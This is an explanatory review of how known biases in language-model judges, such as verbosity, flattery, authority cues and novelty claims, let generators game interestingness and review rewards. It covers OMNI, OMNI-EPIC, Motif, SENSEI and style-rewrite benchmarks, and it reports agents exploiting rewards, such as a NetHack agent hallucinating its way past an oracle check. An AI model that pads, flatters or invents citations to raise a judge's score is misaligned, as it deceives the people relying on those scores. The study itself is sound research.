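# Known biases of language-model judges as weaknesses in interestingness rewards

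## How a judge's bias becomes something a generator can exploit

An open-ended search is a computer program meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, such as tasks for a robot to learn, research ideas or stories. Newness alone is easy to achieve. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but the agent could go on forever without reaching anything worth learning. The search therefore needs a way to tell interesting results from merely new ones, and *OMNI* proposes asking a language model.

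A language model in that role is an *interestingness judge*. It reads a task, an idea or a text and gives a verdict on whether the thing is interesting or novel, and the verdict decides what the search keeps or rewards. The model or search process that produces the things is the *generator*. Language models have known biases as judges, where a *judge bias* is a systematic change in the verdict that comes from a feature with no bearing on merit. Here are two descriptions of one invented idea:

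> Teach a robot arm to sort screws by the sound they make when they fall.

> We propose a novel acoustic paradigm in which a robot arm learns to sort screws by the sound they make when they fall. This groundbreaking direction, whose promise Hartmann showed in 2021, could transform how machines perceive the physical world.

The robot does the same thing in both versions, and Hartmann does not exist. Suppose a judge gives the plain version 6 out of 10 and the grand version 7. For a person who only reads the scores, the extra point is a small measurement error. But if a program uses the scores to choose which descriptions to keep, or to train the model that writes them, the extra point rewards the generator for writing grandly.

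Researchers have tried to avoid using a judge by writing down a formula for interest. Zhang and colleagues review many measurable stand-ins, such as novelty or the speed at which an agent is improving at a task, and argue that each fails once a program optimises it. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty can produce any number of solutions that differ on the surface but are all trivial. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

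*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) instead treats interestingness as learnability for some observer. Its example is a research student who follows another lab's papers. The student finds the work novel if later papers keep getting more surprising, and learnable if reading the earlier papers helps in predicting the next one. The silverware is a problem for this definition because it is learnable but dull. This isn't a strict contradiction, since the silverware example uses "learnable" to mean the agent's success at a task, while this paper uses it to mean the observer's success at prediction. Still, there is no agreed formula for interestingness. A mathematics judge can be checked against an answer key, but when an interestingness judge's scores go up, there is no easy way to find out whether interest has gone up too.

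### Scoring one item or choosing between two

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to use a language model as a judge. In *pointwise* judging, which the paper calls single answer grading, the model reads one item and scores it. In *pairwise* judging, it reads two items and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparing every pair takes many calls, since ten items make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise judging needs only one call per item but may miss small differences.

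*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that scoring answers separately can miss differences between them. GPT-5 scored answers to chat prompts from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty distinct values, so two comparable answers to the same prompt tied 66.5% of the time. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the model directly which answer was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels rated one answer higher, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

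But a judge that nearly always picks a winner will also pick one when the two items don't differ in any relevant way. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chat answers and had another model rewrite the judge's less preferred answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, and preferences derived from pointwise scores flipped in 9%. In a second test, they built pairs of equal quality, so the correct verdict was a tie. Pointwise scores tied in 85 to 93% of those pairs, but the same judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% when asked to compare the answers. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) also claims, in its subtitle, that pairwise comparison amplifies biased preferences. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, lean towards pairwise comparison because, they argue, a lone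 score with no reference answer drifts easily with context.

These findings are more compatible than they seem, because a coarse score hides small differences in both merit and style, while a forced choice reveals them. A generator that uses slightly grander wording will therefore often gain nothing under a coarse score but can win outright under a forced choice. The 35% figure should not be applied to today's judges, since Tripathi and colleagues tested small and mid-sized open models of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 generations.

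### Three ways a verdict steers a generator

The mildest is best-of-several selection. The generator writes several candidates for one prompt, the judge scores them, and the program keeps the top one. Landesberg gives a small worked case. Four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. A judge that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, with an expected quality of about 0.74. He then measures what share of the possible gain over random choice a judge captures:

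recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

where each term is an average quality over many prompts. Over 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, which looks respectable, but at only 0.27 among candidates for the same prompt. The judge was mostly picking up which prompts tend to get good answers, and that is no help in choosing between answers to one of them.

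Bias enters here because selection depends only on differences between candidates for the same prompt. When the judge finds little difference in merit, anything else that affects its scores can determine which candidate is selected. If four descriptions of the screw-sorting robot would all score 6 but a flourish raises one to 7, that one is selected, and the judge will favor the flourish again next time. Selection doesn't change the generator, though, and can only pick from what it happened to write.

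An archive amplifies the effect of a judge's bias, even when no model is being trained. Many open-ended searches store their winners and show some of them to the generator as examples when they ask for the next idea. The generator copies the examples' style as well as their content, so a feature that helped one description win appears more often in the descriptions based on it, and the judge selects for it again. If each winner is 10% longer than the entry that inspired it, descriptions are 2.6 times as long after ten rounds, even though no single verdict looks odd.

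Reinforcement learning changes the generator's own weights. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in outline works like this:

1. The training program takes one prompt and has the generator write a group of outputs, say four.
2. The judge scores each output.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score, and in the usual version divides the result by the spread (the standard deviation) of the group's scores. What remains is each output's *advantage*.
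4. The program adjusts the generator's weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.
5. It repeats this over many prompts, many times.

If three plain descriptions in a group score 6 and a grand one scores 7, the average is 6.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the plain ones get advantages of about −0.6 and the grand one about +1.7. If the fourth description had instead been a brilliant idea that scored 10, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every group the same spread. So when nothing else affects the differences in score, a one-point bias has as much effect on training as a four-point difference in merit would. If all four descriptions score the same, every advantage is zero and the generator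 learns nothing from that prompt.

A bias can change a reward without changing which item wins. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. With cues such as a fake citation or an emotional tone, the median model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. An evaluator who counts only winners would miss these shifts, even though each one would change the reward in training that uses the probability as its reward.

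### The documented biases

| Bias | Definition | Its form when the question is "is this interesting?" |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity bias | a preference for longer text at equal content | The judge rates the screw-sorting idea higher once two more sentences restate it. |
| Position bias | a preference for an item because of its place in the prompt | Of two game levels, the judge calls whichever comes first the more interesting. |
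| Self-preference | a preference for text by the judge itself or by a model of its family | The judge finds a story premise fresher when a sibling model wrote it than when a rival model wrote one just as good. |
| Flattering framing | wording that praises the work or inflates its importance without adding content | "Could transform how machines perceive the physical world" adds a point. |
| Authority cues | signs of expert backing, whatever the evidence behind them | A reference to a paper by Hartmann makes the idea look like a step in a serious line of work. |
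| Keyword sensitivity | a change in score that particular words cause | "Novel acoustic paradigm" scores higher than "new way of using sound". |

Zheng and colleagues described position, verbosity and self-preference biases in 2023, though they could not tell from their data whether self-preference, which they called self-enhancement, was real. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* and a paper by Panickssery and colleagues both focused on self-preference in 2024. Work on authority cues goes back to the same year, when Chen and colleagues found that made-up references could sway a judge. Ye and colleagues included authority in CALM, a catalogue of twelve biases that tests each one by changing one thing in the judge's prompt and checking whether the verdict changes.

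Flattering framing has a less direct source in the literature. Tripathi and colleagues credit Sharma and colleagues (2023) with the finding that models favour replies that flatter the user. Praise for one's own idea is similar but may not have the same effect. CALM does not list keyword sensitivity, which may be a gap in its catalogue. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which proposes a way to correct many biases at once, acknowledges that judges may have other, undocumented biases.

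### Noise, or something to exploit

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as r\* and the measured stand-in as r̃, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Hacking occurs when training moves the generator towards outputs with a high r̃ and a falling r\*. They expect the generator to exploit surface features such as length and flattery first, since writing more words is easier for a model than reasoning better. A reward from an AI judge also inherits that judge's blind spots.

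A generator can exploit a judge's bias only if it can vary the feature that triggers the bias and doing so raises the reward. Otherwise, the bias may still distort verdicts, but training won't teach the generator to exploit it.

Generators mostly can't exploit position bias, because the program that builds the prompt decides which item comes first. If the program shuffles the order, the bias adds noise, which lets some worse items win and slows learning but doesn't reward any way of writing. Zheng and colleagues suggest either shuffling or asking twice with the order reversed and counting a win only when both verdicts agree. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that asking twice lowered the accuracy of three of five judges by between 6.5 and 11 points on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. If the program always shows the archive's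 current entry first, a judge that prefers the first slot consistently favours old entries over new ones, and the generator can't exploit this by changing how it words the new ones.

Position bias has also shrunk a good deal. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers and measured how often the verdict changed, beyond the changes expected from simply repeating the comparison. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 21%, while none of five language models from 2026 changed more than 6%. The typed decision models still changed between 8% and 24%.

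Any generator can write more, but whether that earns a higher reward depends on the judge. Soumik gave five judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, near zero for GPT-4o, and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five of the newer language-model judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found judges that read images as well as text more vulnerable to wordiness than to order. A generator would therefore learn to pad or trim depending on the judge. Trimming is also a response to bias if the judge favors brevity too strongly, but it seems unlikely to do as much damage.

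Many bias benchmarks don't help with the second question because they put the cue on the worse answer. CALM adds padding to the worse answer and, in its examples, puts fake citations there too. A judge biased against citations will then reject the worse answer, as it should, and look robust. Lukassen and colleagues also put citations on the better answer. Without fake citations, the typical typed decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time. That rose to 81% when the worse answer had a fake citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had one. The 2026 language-model judges were also biased against a better answer with a fake citation. With judges like these, the grand version of the screw-sorting idea would probably score higher without its Hartmann citation. Whether a real citation would also lower its score is unknown, since all the citations in the experiment were invented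 and some were implausible.

The generator has complete control over tone, but the effect of tone on a judge is the hardest to predict. Tripathi and colleagues found that their judges favored assertive and flattering rewrites, even when told to consider only whether the answer followed a required format. Lukassen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with emotional rewrites. Making the better answer cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and it also made the 2026 language-model judges less accurate. But those were answers to school mathematics and science questions, where strong emotion is out of place, and the rewrites may have made the answers less clear. Lukassen and colleagues warn that verdicts may depend more on tone and style when there is no correct answer. Whether an idea is interesting is such a verdict, and enthusiasm looks normal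 in a pitch for an idea. Confident praise of its own work therefore seems more likely to help a generator than raw emotion, but neither experiment tested this.

The effect of self-preference depends on the set-up. In GRPO, every output in a group comes from the same generator, so if the judge adds a point for outputs from its own model family, all of them get it and the subtraction in step 3 removes it. In an archive that several models feed, the point isn't removed, and outputs from the judge's family gradually fill the archive. A generator from another family can still change its style, and if style is what the judge responds to, training could pull the generator towards writing like the judge.

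## OMNI and its successors: what an interestingness judge reads

In the first OMNI experiments, the generator couldn't exploit a bias toward long or grand wording because it wrote nothing that the judge read. The judge steered an agent, a program learning to act in a game, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the full list of tasks before training began.

OMNI's main game was Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The paper counted 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. It then added 90 boring tasks, which only repeat an interesting one ("collect 7 wood"), and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed.

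OMNI first filters this list by *learning progress*, meaning how fast the agent's ability on a task is changing. The program regularly tests the agent on every task and corrects each success rate for luck, so that an agent doing no better than random moves scores zero. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the result and compares them:

progress = |f(fast average) − f(slow average)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

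The function f stretches differences at low success rates. A fast average of 20% against a slow one of 10% gives a difference of 0.19, while 90% against 80% gives about 0.015, so the agent mostly practises tasks it has just begun to manage. A falling success rate also counts, which brings back tasks the agent is forgetting.

This filter removes the 1,023 hopeless tasks, because success on them never changes. It doesn't remove "collect 7 wood", which is learnable but dull, like rearranging silverware, so OMNI leaves that to the judge, GPT-3. A short prompt cast GPT-3 as a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible. The prompt then listed the names of tasks the player could already do and the names of tasks to rate, and GPT-3 labeled each task in the second list True (interesting) or False (boring).

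The program builds the "can already do" list one task at a time. It starts with the task that has the highest success rate and prompts GPT-3 to identify which of the others are now boring. It then adds the remaining task with the highest success rate and prompts GPT-3 again, repeating this until it has sorted every task. Finally, it multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent practises an interesting task a thousand times as often as a boring one with equal learning progress.

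Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing tasks, with ten runs of each. After 100 million steps, an agent that practised tasks at random had learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks, meaning that it succeeded at them at least 20% of the time. Agents learned 9 when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone and 14 when they were chosen by OMNI. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, GPT-4 was the judge and the totals were 1, 4 and 8 respectively. A hand-written rule that labelled every task correctly did about as well as the language models.

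These results are from 2023, and later models have long since overtaken the ones tested. GPT-3's prompt also showed it the kind of task the experiment counted as boring, which was a numbered repeat. The first of the prompt's three worked examples described a player who could collect wood and marked "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as False. The near-tie with the hand-written rule therefore shows that GPT-3 could extend a pattern from its prompt, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 shares human taste.

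### Two accidental tests of wording

Zhang and colleagues also ran two experiments that are relevant to how wording affects the judge, though they designed them for other reasons. In one, they added synonyms to the Crafter list, so that "gather wood" and "harvest wood" sat beside "collect wood". GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, so it didn't treat a new name for an old task as novel.

In this case GPT-3's judgment was wrong for the agent, which had no knowledge of English and had to learn each phrase separately. When the researchers added that fact to the prompt, GPT-3 labelled the synonyms interesting instead, and the number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393. The result is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about relabelled ideas, but it only covers swaps of one plain verb for another, with no claim that the renamed task was groundbreaking.

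The second experiment replaced the judge with a program. The program uses a sentence-embedding model to turn each task name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar meanings are close together. It then clusters nearby names and treats a task as interesting if it falls outside the clusters already explored. The program did as well as GPT-3 when numbered repeats were the only boring tasks, but significantly worse when the researchers added compounds such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The researchers suggest that it may rate "collect wood and stone" too highly relative to "collect coal", because the first is a longer, compound sentence and the second is grammatically similar to "collect wood".

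If they are right, this is a verbosity bias in a measure that involves no opinions. Replacing a language model with a program removes wording biases only if the program measures something other than words. The task names were fixed, so no generator could exploit this bias here, but one that wrote its own names could have made a task seem more novel by joining two old tasks with "and".

### When a model writes the proposals

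Because a fixed list of tasks eventually runs out, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate new ones for a simulated kitchen. Given a list of what the agent could and couldn't do, GPT-4 proposed three new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 using learning progress alone and none using random choice. However, both baselines drew their tasks at random, and most of those tasks were too hard, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing interesting tasks. No second model judged the proposals, so GPT-4's judgments of interestingness affected training only through the tasks it proposed.

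*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to write tasks and another to judge whether they are interesting. Claude 3 Opus receives up to five tasks that the robot has learned and five that it has failed, and describes a new one in prose. It then writes Python code that builds the simulated world and defines the robot's reward. GPT-4o receives the description and code along with the ten most similar tasks in the archive, gives its reasoning, and answers Yes or No to whether the new task is interesting. If the answer is Yes, the system trains the robot on the task; otherwise it discards the task.

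The judge's prompt sets a low bar. A task counts as interesting if it meets any one of five conditions:

- It is novel compared with the old tasks.
- It is creative or surprising.
- It is fun or engaging to watch.
- It is not too easy for the robot.
- It is useful according to humans.

GPT-4o can roughly check a task's novelty against the ten archived tasks. Fun and usefulness are easier for a description to simply assert. Claude writes the descriptions, and its instructions list much the same criteria that GPT-4o uses to judge them. One description, for a task about knocking over a tower, explains that the blocks have different colours "to make the environment visually rich". The code does colour the blocks, but the explanation is written for a reader and does nothing for the robot.

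Task descriptions can also include things that the code doesn't implement. Faldor and colleagues present a construction-site clean-up as a sample of the system's creativity. In the description, a bulldozer pushes piles of dirt around, an excavator swings its arm, and the robot must pick up bricks, metal and planks and carry them to labelled bins. The code contains no dirt, represents the bulldozer as a yellow box and the excavator as a cyan ball, and counts a brick as picked up when the robot touches it. Claude had been instructed to avoid tasks that involve picking things up or carrying them, since the robot can do neither. GPT-4o had the code and could have noticed these differences, but a judge that relied on the description would have rated a much richer environment than the one the robot was in. Rewriting the description while keeping the code fixed would directly test how much the description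 affects the judge's rating.

Claude can therefore exploit nearly every wording bias by writing more, using fashionable terms, praising the task or citing an authority. It would gain little from self-preference, because the judge comes from another model family and Claude wrote everything in the archive except the seed tasks. Claude can't affect position, because the prompt always puts the old tasks before the new one.

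Using that reach would have gained Claude little in the one training run that the paper describes in detail. GPT-4o accepted 22 of 23 proposals, of which the robot learned 16 and failed at 6. A more persuasive pitch could therefore have changed almost no verdicts, and an enthusiastic Yes counts the same as any other. Because Claude's weights never change, the judge can influence later proposals only by keeping a task out of the archive, and hence out of the examples that Claude sees, which it rarely did.

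The quantitative results don't show how good the judge is. OMNI-EPIC produced a more varied archive than a version that removed both the judge and the request for interesting tasks from Claude's prompt, so either change could explain the difference. Faldor and colleagues also had a language model assess whether each learned task was interesting given the earlier ones. It approved all of them, which could mean that the tasks were excellent or that the judge was lenient. Their study with 50 people tested whether the robot had completed its tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting.

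Zhang and colleagues expected Goodhart's law to apply to the judge too if someone fine-tuned a task generator to score well with it, and they proposed updating the judge with human ratings. OMNI-EPIC did not fine-tune its generator, so the system is vulnerable to this problem but has not yet been trained in a way that would expose it.

### When the agent can only act

The text that reaches a judge doesn't have to come from the generator. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, worked with NetHack, a dungeon game that prints short messages such as "The door opens." They collected messages from the play of other agents and showed them in pairs to Llama 2, which chose the better one or neither. Their usual prompt hinted at good play, such as killing monsters and collecting gold, so Llama 2 was judging promise more than interest. They then trained a small reward model to give each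 message a score r that reproduces those choices:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Llama 2 made all its judgments before the new agent began playing. When the agent triggered a message whose score was above a threshold, its reward was that score divided by a power of the number of times the message had already appeared in the game.

The judge reads text, but the agent can't pad a message or make it more flattering, because the game's programmers wrote them all. The agent can still choose which messages to trigger, so if Llama 2 scores a message too highly because of its wording, the agent can seek out the event that produces it. Some of the highest-scoring messages suggest how this could happen. With a prompt that favoured collecting gold, "In what direction?" scored near the top, although the game displays it whenever a command needs a direction, whether or not gold is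 nearby. With a prompt that favoured combat, "You miss the newt" was among the highest-scoring messages, along with "You hit the newt". Dividing by the count limits how much reward an agent can get by repeatedly triggering the direction question.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. But Klissarov and colleagues also document an exploit by an agent given both Motif's reward and a reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time while hardly ever leaving the first level. It waited for a yellow mold, killed it, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate. Then it stayed near another monster without attacking until that monster appeared to be the oracle, which was enough to pass the game's success check.

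The agent exploited the environment's own reward, not an interestingness judge. Llama 2's preferences still played a part, because an agent trained on the environment's reward alone never found the trick. When the researchers reworded their own prompt to Llama 2, keeping nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon as intended.

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) used images instead of messages. GPT-4 compared pairs of images collected by an earlier agent as it explored the environment, and chose the more interesting image in each pair. As in Motif, the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. They tested it in small NetHack-style dungeons and on a simulated robot arm at a desk. GPT-4 also read a short description of the environment, which either the researchers supplied or GPT-4 wrote from an image. The exploring agent did not influence this description.

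An agent can't use an image to pad or flatter, but it can still find a high-reward state and stay there. In one dungeon, the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest. GPT-4's choices had led to a high reward for standing at the chest with the key, and opening the chest ended the episode. An agent trained on the interestingness reward alone often fetched the key, walked to the chest and stayed beside it. This is the clearest case in these four systems of an agent collecting an interestingness reward without doing the interesting thing.

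Sancaktar and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reward for uncertainty, meaning disagreement among several models that predict what will happen next. The full system weights uncertainty more heavily once the agent reaches a state that the reward model rates as interesting. The full system's agent opened the chest more often, and at the desk it handled most objects more than agents driven by uncertainty alone did. The image judge's verdicts got worse when one object hid another, so the researchers gave it a second camera angle.

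### Which wording each generator controls

| System | What the judge or measure reads | Who produced it | What the generator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI with a fixed list | Names of tasks | The researchers | No wording; its success rates affect which tasks count as mastered |
| OMNI's embedding measure | Names of tasks | The researchers | No wording |
| OMNI-EPIC | A prose description and code for the new task, plus ten archived tasks | Claude 3 Opus, apart from the seed tasks | Length, tone, keywords, claims of usefulness and citations |
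| Motif | Pairs of short game messages | The game's programmers, through other agents' play | Which messages appear, but not their words |
| SENSEI | Pairs of images and a description of the environment | The simulator, through an earlier agent's play; the description came from the researchers or GPT-4 | What the camera sees |

The comparison supports the view that free-text proposals expose a judge to wording biases and that fixed lists and images largely prevent this. That view rests on whether the agent can influence the wording the judge reads, since none of the four papers measured how much a grander description raises a verdict. Motif also shows that exposure doesn't depend simply on whether the judge reads text or images. Its judge reads only text, but the agent can't flatter it because the agent doesn't write that text.

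Keeping the generator from writing what the judge reads makes it harder to get new proposals. The fixed list in Crafter could never have produced a construction site, even a simple one, and Motif and SENSEI reward events inside a world that somebody else built. A designer who wants new proposals could show the judge only the code, without its descriptions and comments, or a recording of the simulation. In the code, a cyan ball would still have the variable name "excavator", while the recording would show only a ball.

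## The same research reworded: length, grand framing and claims of novelty

The OMNI-EPIC team didn't test the effect of wording alone, but in 2026 several other teams tested it on research. They changed the style of an idea or a paper, tried to keep the science the same, and compared the scores. Their judges rated research quality, which is broader than interest because it includes soundness. But the criteria included novelty and significance, and the judges faced the same difficulty as a judge in an automated search for ideas, because whoever wrote the text has an incentive to get a high score.

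### Fifteen versions of each idea

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 research ideas from papers at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite them. The result is a benchmark called SciStyleBench, with 15 versions of each idea:

- Three versions serve as references: the original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
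- Five change only the style. They make the text wordier, add a grand vision, sound overconfident, stress novelty or stress applications.
- Three change the substance. A hollow version keeps the persuasive language but removes the support, a flawed one contains a logical weakness, and an enriched one adds real information.
- Four are mixtures. For example, one gives a hollow idea a grand vision and claims of novelty, and another, called Ultimate Hype, combines vision, novelty and applications.

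A writer could strip the screw-sorting idea of its substance by promising that it will transform how machines perceive the world and leaving out that the robot listens to the screws fall.

Each judge scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. It did this in three settings: with no other literature, with papers from a fixed pool for the idea's field, and with the 50 papers most relevant to the idea. In the last two, the judge read only the papers' titles and abstracts. Each setting had 9,000 evaluations.

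The comparison depends on the style-only rewrites keeping the science intact. Two people checked 320 pairs and found the same substance in 93.1% and the same quality in 90.9%. The published breakdown covers only 240 of those pairs and leaves out the version that stresses novelty, the most important one for an interestingness judge. Ultimate Hype, which also stresses novelty, did worst in the breakdown. The checkers thought its quality matched the source in 82.5% of pairs, so a change in the judge's score may have been justified in about one pair in six.

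### Style sensitivity and the ability to tell good ideas from bad

Ji and colleagues use three measures. One is the score change from style alone:

score change = average of |(restyled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

The average covers all the ideas and all five criteria. The plain version's score cancels out, leaving the distance between the restyled version's score and the paraphrase's. The measure ignores direction, so losing a point counts the same as gaining one. It also includes randomness, because a judge can score the same text differently on different occasions.

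The second measure is how often a judge scores a version with better substance above one with worse substance, such as enriched above plain or plain above flawed. The third is how often it scores a strong idea in plain language above a weak idea in persuasive language. A tie counts as a failure in both measures.

The table gives each model's average over the three settings when it judged the ideas directly, with no special instructions about style.

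| Judge | Score change from style | Better substance scored higher | Plain strong idea beat dressed-up weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.979 | 0.143 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.278 | 0.457 | 0.567 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |

On average, changing the style moved a score by a little over half a point, and the judges put the better idea ahead only about half the time, which is close to guessing. Much of that poor result comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Without it, the averages are 0.43, 0.62 and 0.70. None of the four judges was among the strongest models available in 2026, so the averages are weak evidence of how often a leading model would make these mistakes.

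Qwen3.5-4B reacted to style more than the larger Qwen model and DeepSeek did, but it was also the best at recognizing substance. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will seem unaffected by style, so a small score change is a good sign only if the judge can still tell ideas apart. In the extreme case, the scores of OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, moved by only 0.078 with the fixed pool of literature, but it never scored a better version above a worse one.

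The same problem complicates the retrieval results. Across the four general-purpose models, retrieving papers relevant to the idea cut the average score change from 0.73 to 0.32. But the rate at which better substance scored higher also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44, and the rate for plain strong ideas fell from 0.58 to 0.53. DeepSeek's score change dropped from 0.49 to 0.20, while its recognition of better substance dropped from 0.76 to 0.40. Retrieval seems to have made these judges less responsive to merit as well as to wording. OMNI-EPIC also uses a form of retrieval when it shows its judge archived tasks, and these results give little reason to expect those tasks to stop a grand description from winning.

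Telling judges to consider the influence of style before scoring barely changed the averages, which moved to 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571. Qwen3.5-27B became better at recognizing substance, but its scores also moved more with style. Qwen3.5-4B got worse on all three measures.

Ji and colleagues had more success with SciStyleExtractor, a small model that reads the idea first and gives the judge a note. The note names the style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral writing and warns against rewarding the difference. They trained the extractor so that a judge with its notes would score ideas much like a judge with ideal notes. The averages became 0.501, 0.759 and 0.899. The judges improved mostly at telling good ideas from bad, and style alone still moved scores by half a point. When a general-purpose model wrote the notes instead, plainly written strong ideas also won more often, but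 the score change rose to 0.999, which suggests that the judges overcorrected. The extractor also learned from the benchmark's kind of rewrites, so a generator in training could find a style that the extractor had never seen.

### What happens to the shortlist, and to novelty

Ji and colleagues also ranked all 600 ideas in their plain versions and again in each of the other styles, then checked how much the top of the list had changed. The top 5 changed by 4.6% and the top 30 by 15.9%. If those are shares of places, about one top-5 list in four had a new entry, and nearly five of the top 30 ideas were different.

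This test probably understates what a single grand pitch could gain, because all 600 ideas changed style together. An equal bonus for every idea can't change their order, so the shortlist changed only because some ideas gained more than others from the new style, or because of randomness. In a real search, a grand pitch may compete with plain ones and benefit from its whole bonus.

It is less clear that the bonus would come from higher novelty scores. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points on average, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. If these figures cover the same judgments as the overall 0.566, the other three criteria (novelty, significance and rigor) changed by about 0.31 on average. Some of the change in clarity is legitimate, since a wordy version of an idea may be harder to follow. Ji and colleagues don't report novelty scores for each version, so we can't tell from SciStyleBench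 whether stressing novelty or adding length makes an idea seem more novel.

### Abstracts that claim to be first

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied novelty claims in published articles instead of rewrites. The 99,245 articles came from the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract, using the REF's one-to-four-star scale.

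To find claims of novelty, the two researchers collected 30,303 common three-word phrases from the abstracts. A language model narrowed these to 810, and both researchers accepted 282 as clear signs of a claim, such as "the first evidence" or "a novel approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one.

Those abstracts had higher average scores in all four of the REF's main panels, by between 0.08 and 0.11 stars. The difference was concentrated in originality, which ChatGPT-5 mini scored separately from significance and rigor:

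| Panel | Originality gap | Significance gap | Rigor gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: health and life sciences | +0.116 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| B: engineering, physical sciences and mathematics | +0.103 | +0.027 | −0.009 |
| D: arts and humanities | +0.074 | +0.053 | +0.037 |

In panel C, the social sciences, the originality gap was 0.133, again the largest of the three. Originality also had the largest gap in 30 of the REF's 34 subject units. The four exceptions were all in the arts and humanities, where few abstracts contained any of the phrases.

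This pattern could arise because ChatGPT rewards the word "novel" or because researchers with original results tend to say so. Kousha and Thelwall can't separate these explanations because they compared different articles rather than two versions of the same article. Abstract length could also contribute, since longer abstracts have more room for a novelty phrase and may receive higher ChatGPT scores anyway.

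They tried to account for quality by comparing ChatGPT's ranking of each article with the REF's results. Abstracts with novelty phrases ranked higher under ChatGPT than under the REF in 33 of 34 units, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. But the REF had deleted its scores for individual articles, so they used each department's average instead. An unusually original article from an average department would therefore rank higher under ChatGPT than its department's average, even if ChatGPT had judged it perfectly.

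Abstracts containing "report the first" scored an average of 0.348 higher for originality than abstracts with other novelty phrases, while those containing "for the first" scored only 0.094 higher. Both phrases include "first", so the gap probably reflects the articles' topics or fields as well as their wording.

Even if the phrase did cause the higher score, the judge wasn't necessarily biased. A claim like "This is the first report of the disease in cattle" is relevant to originality, and a judge should give it some weight if it is true. But ChatGPT had only the title and abstract, so it probably couldn't check. An interestingness judge that reads a short pitch has much the same problem, and a generator can falsely claim to be first.

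### Rewriting the claim but keeping the paper

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Ming Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite the full text of 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, changing the claims but not the research. One version of each paper asserted its novelty more strongly and another stated it more cautiously. The team made similar pairs for five other features, including how strongly the paper emphasized its evidence and how broadly it described its scope. Five models then reviewed every version and rated it on a ten-point scale.

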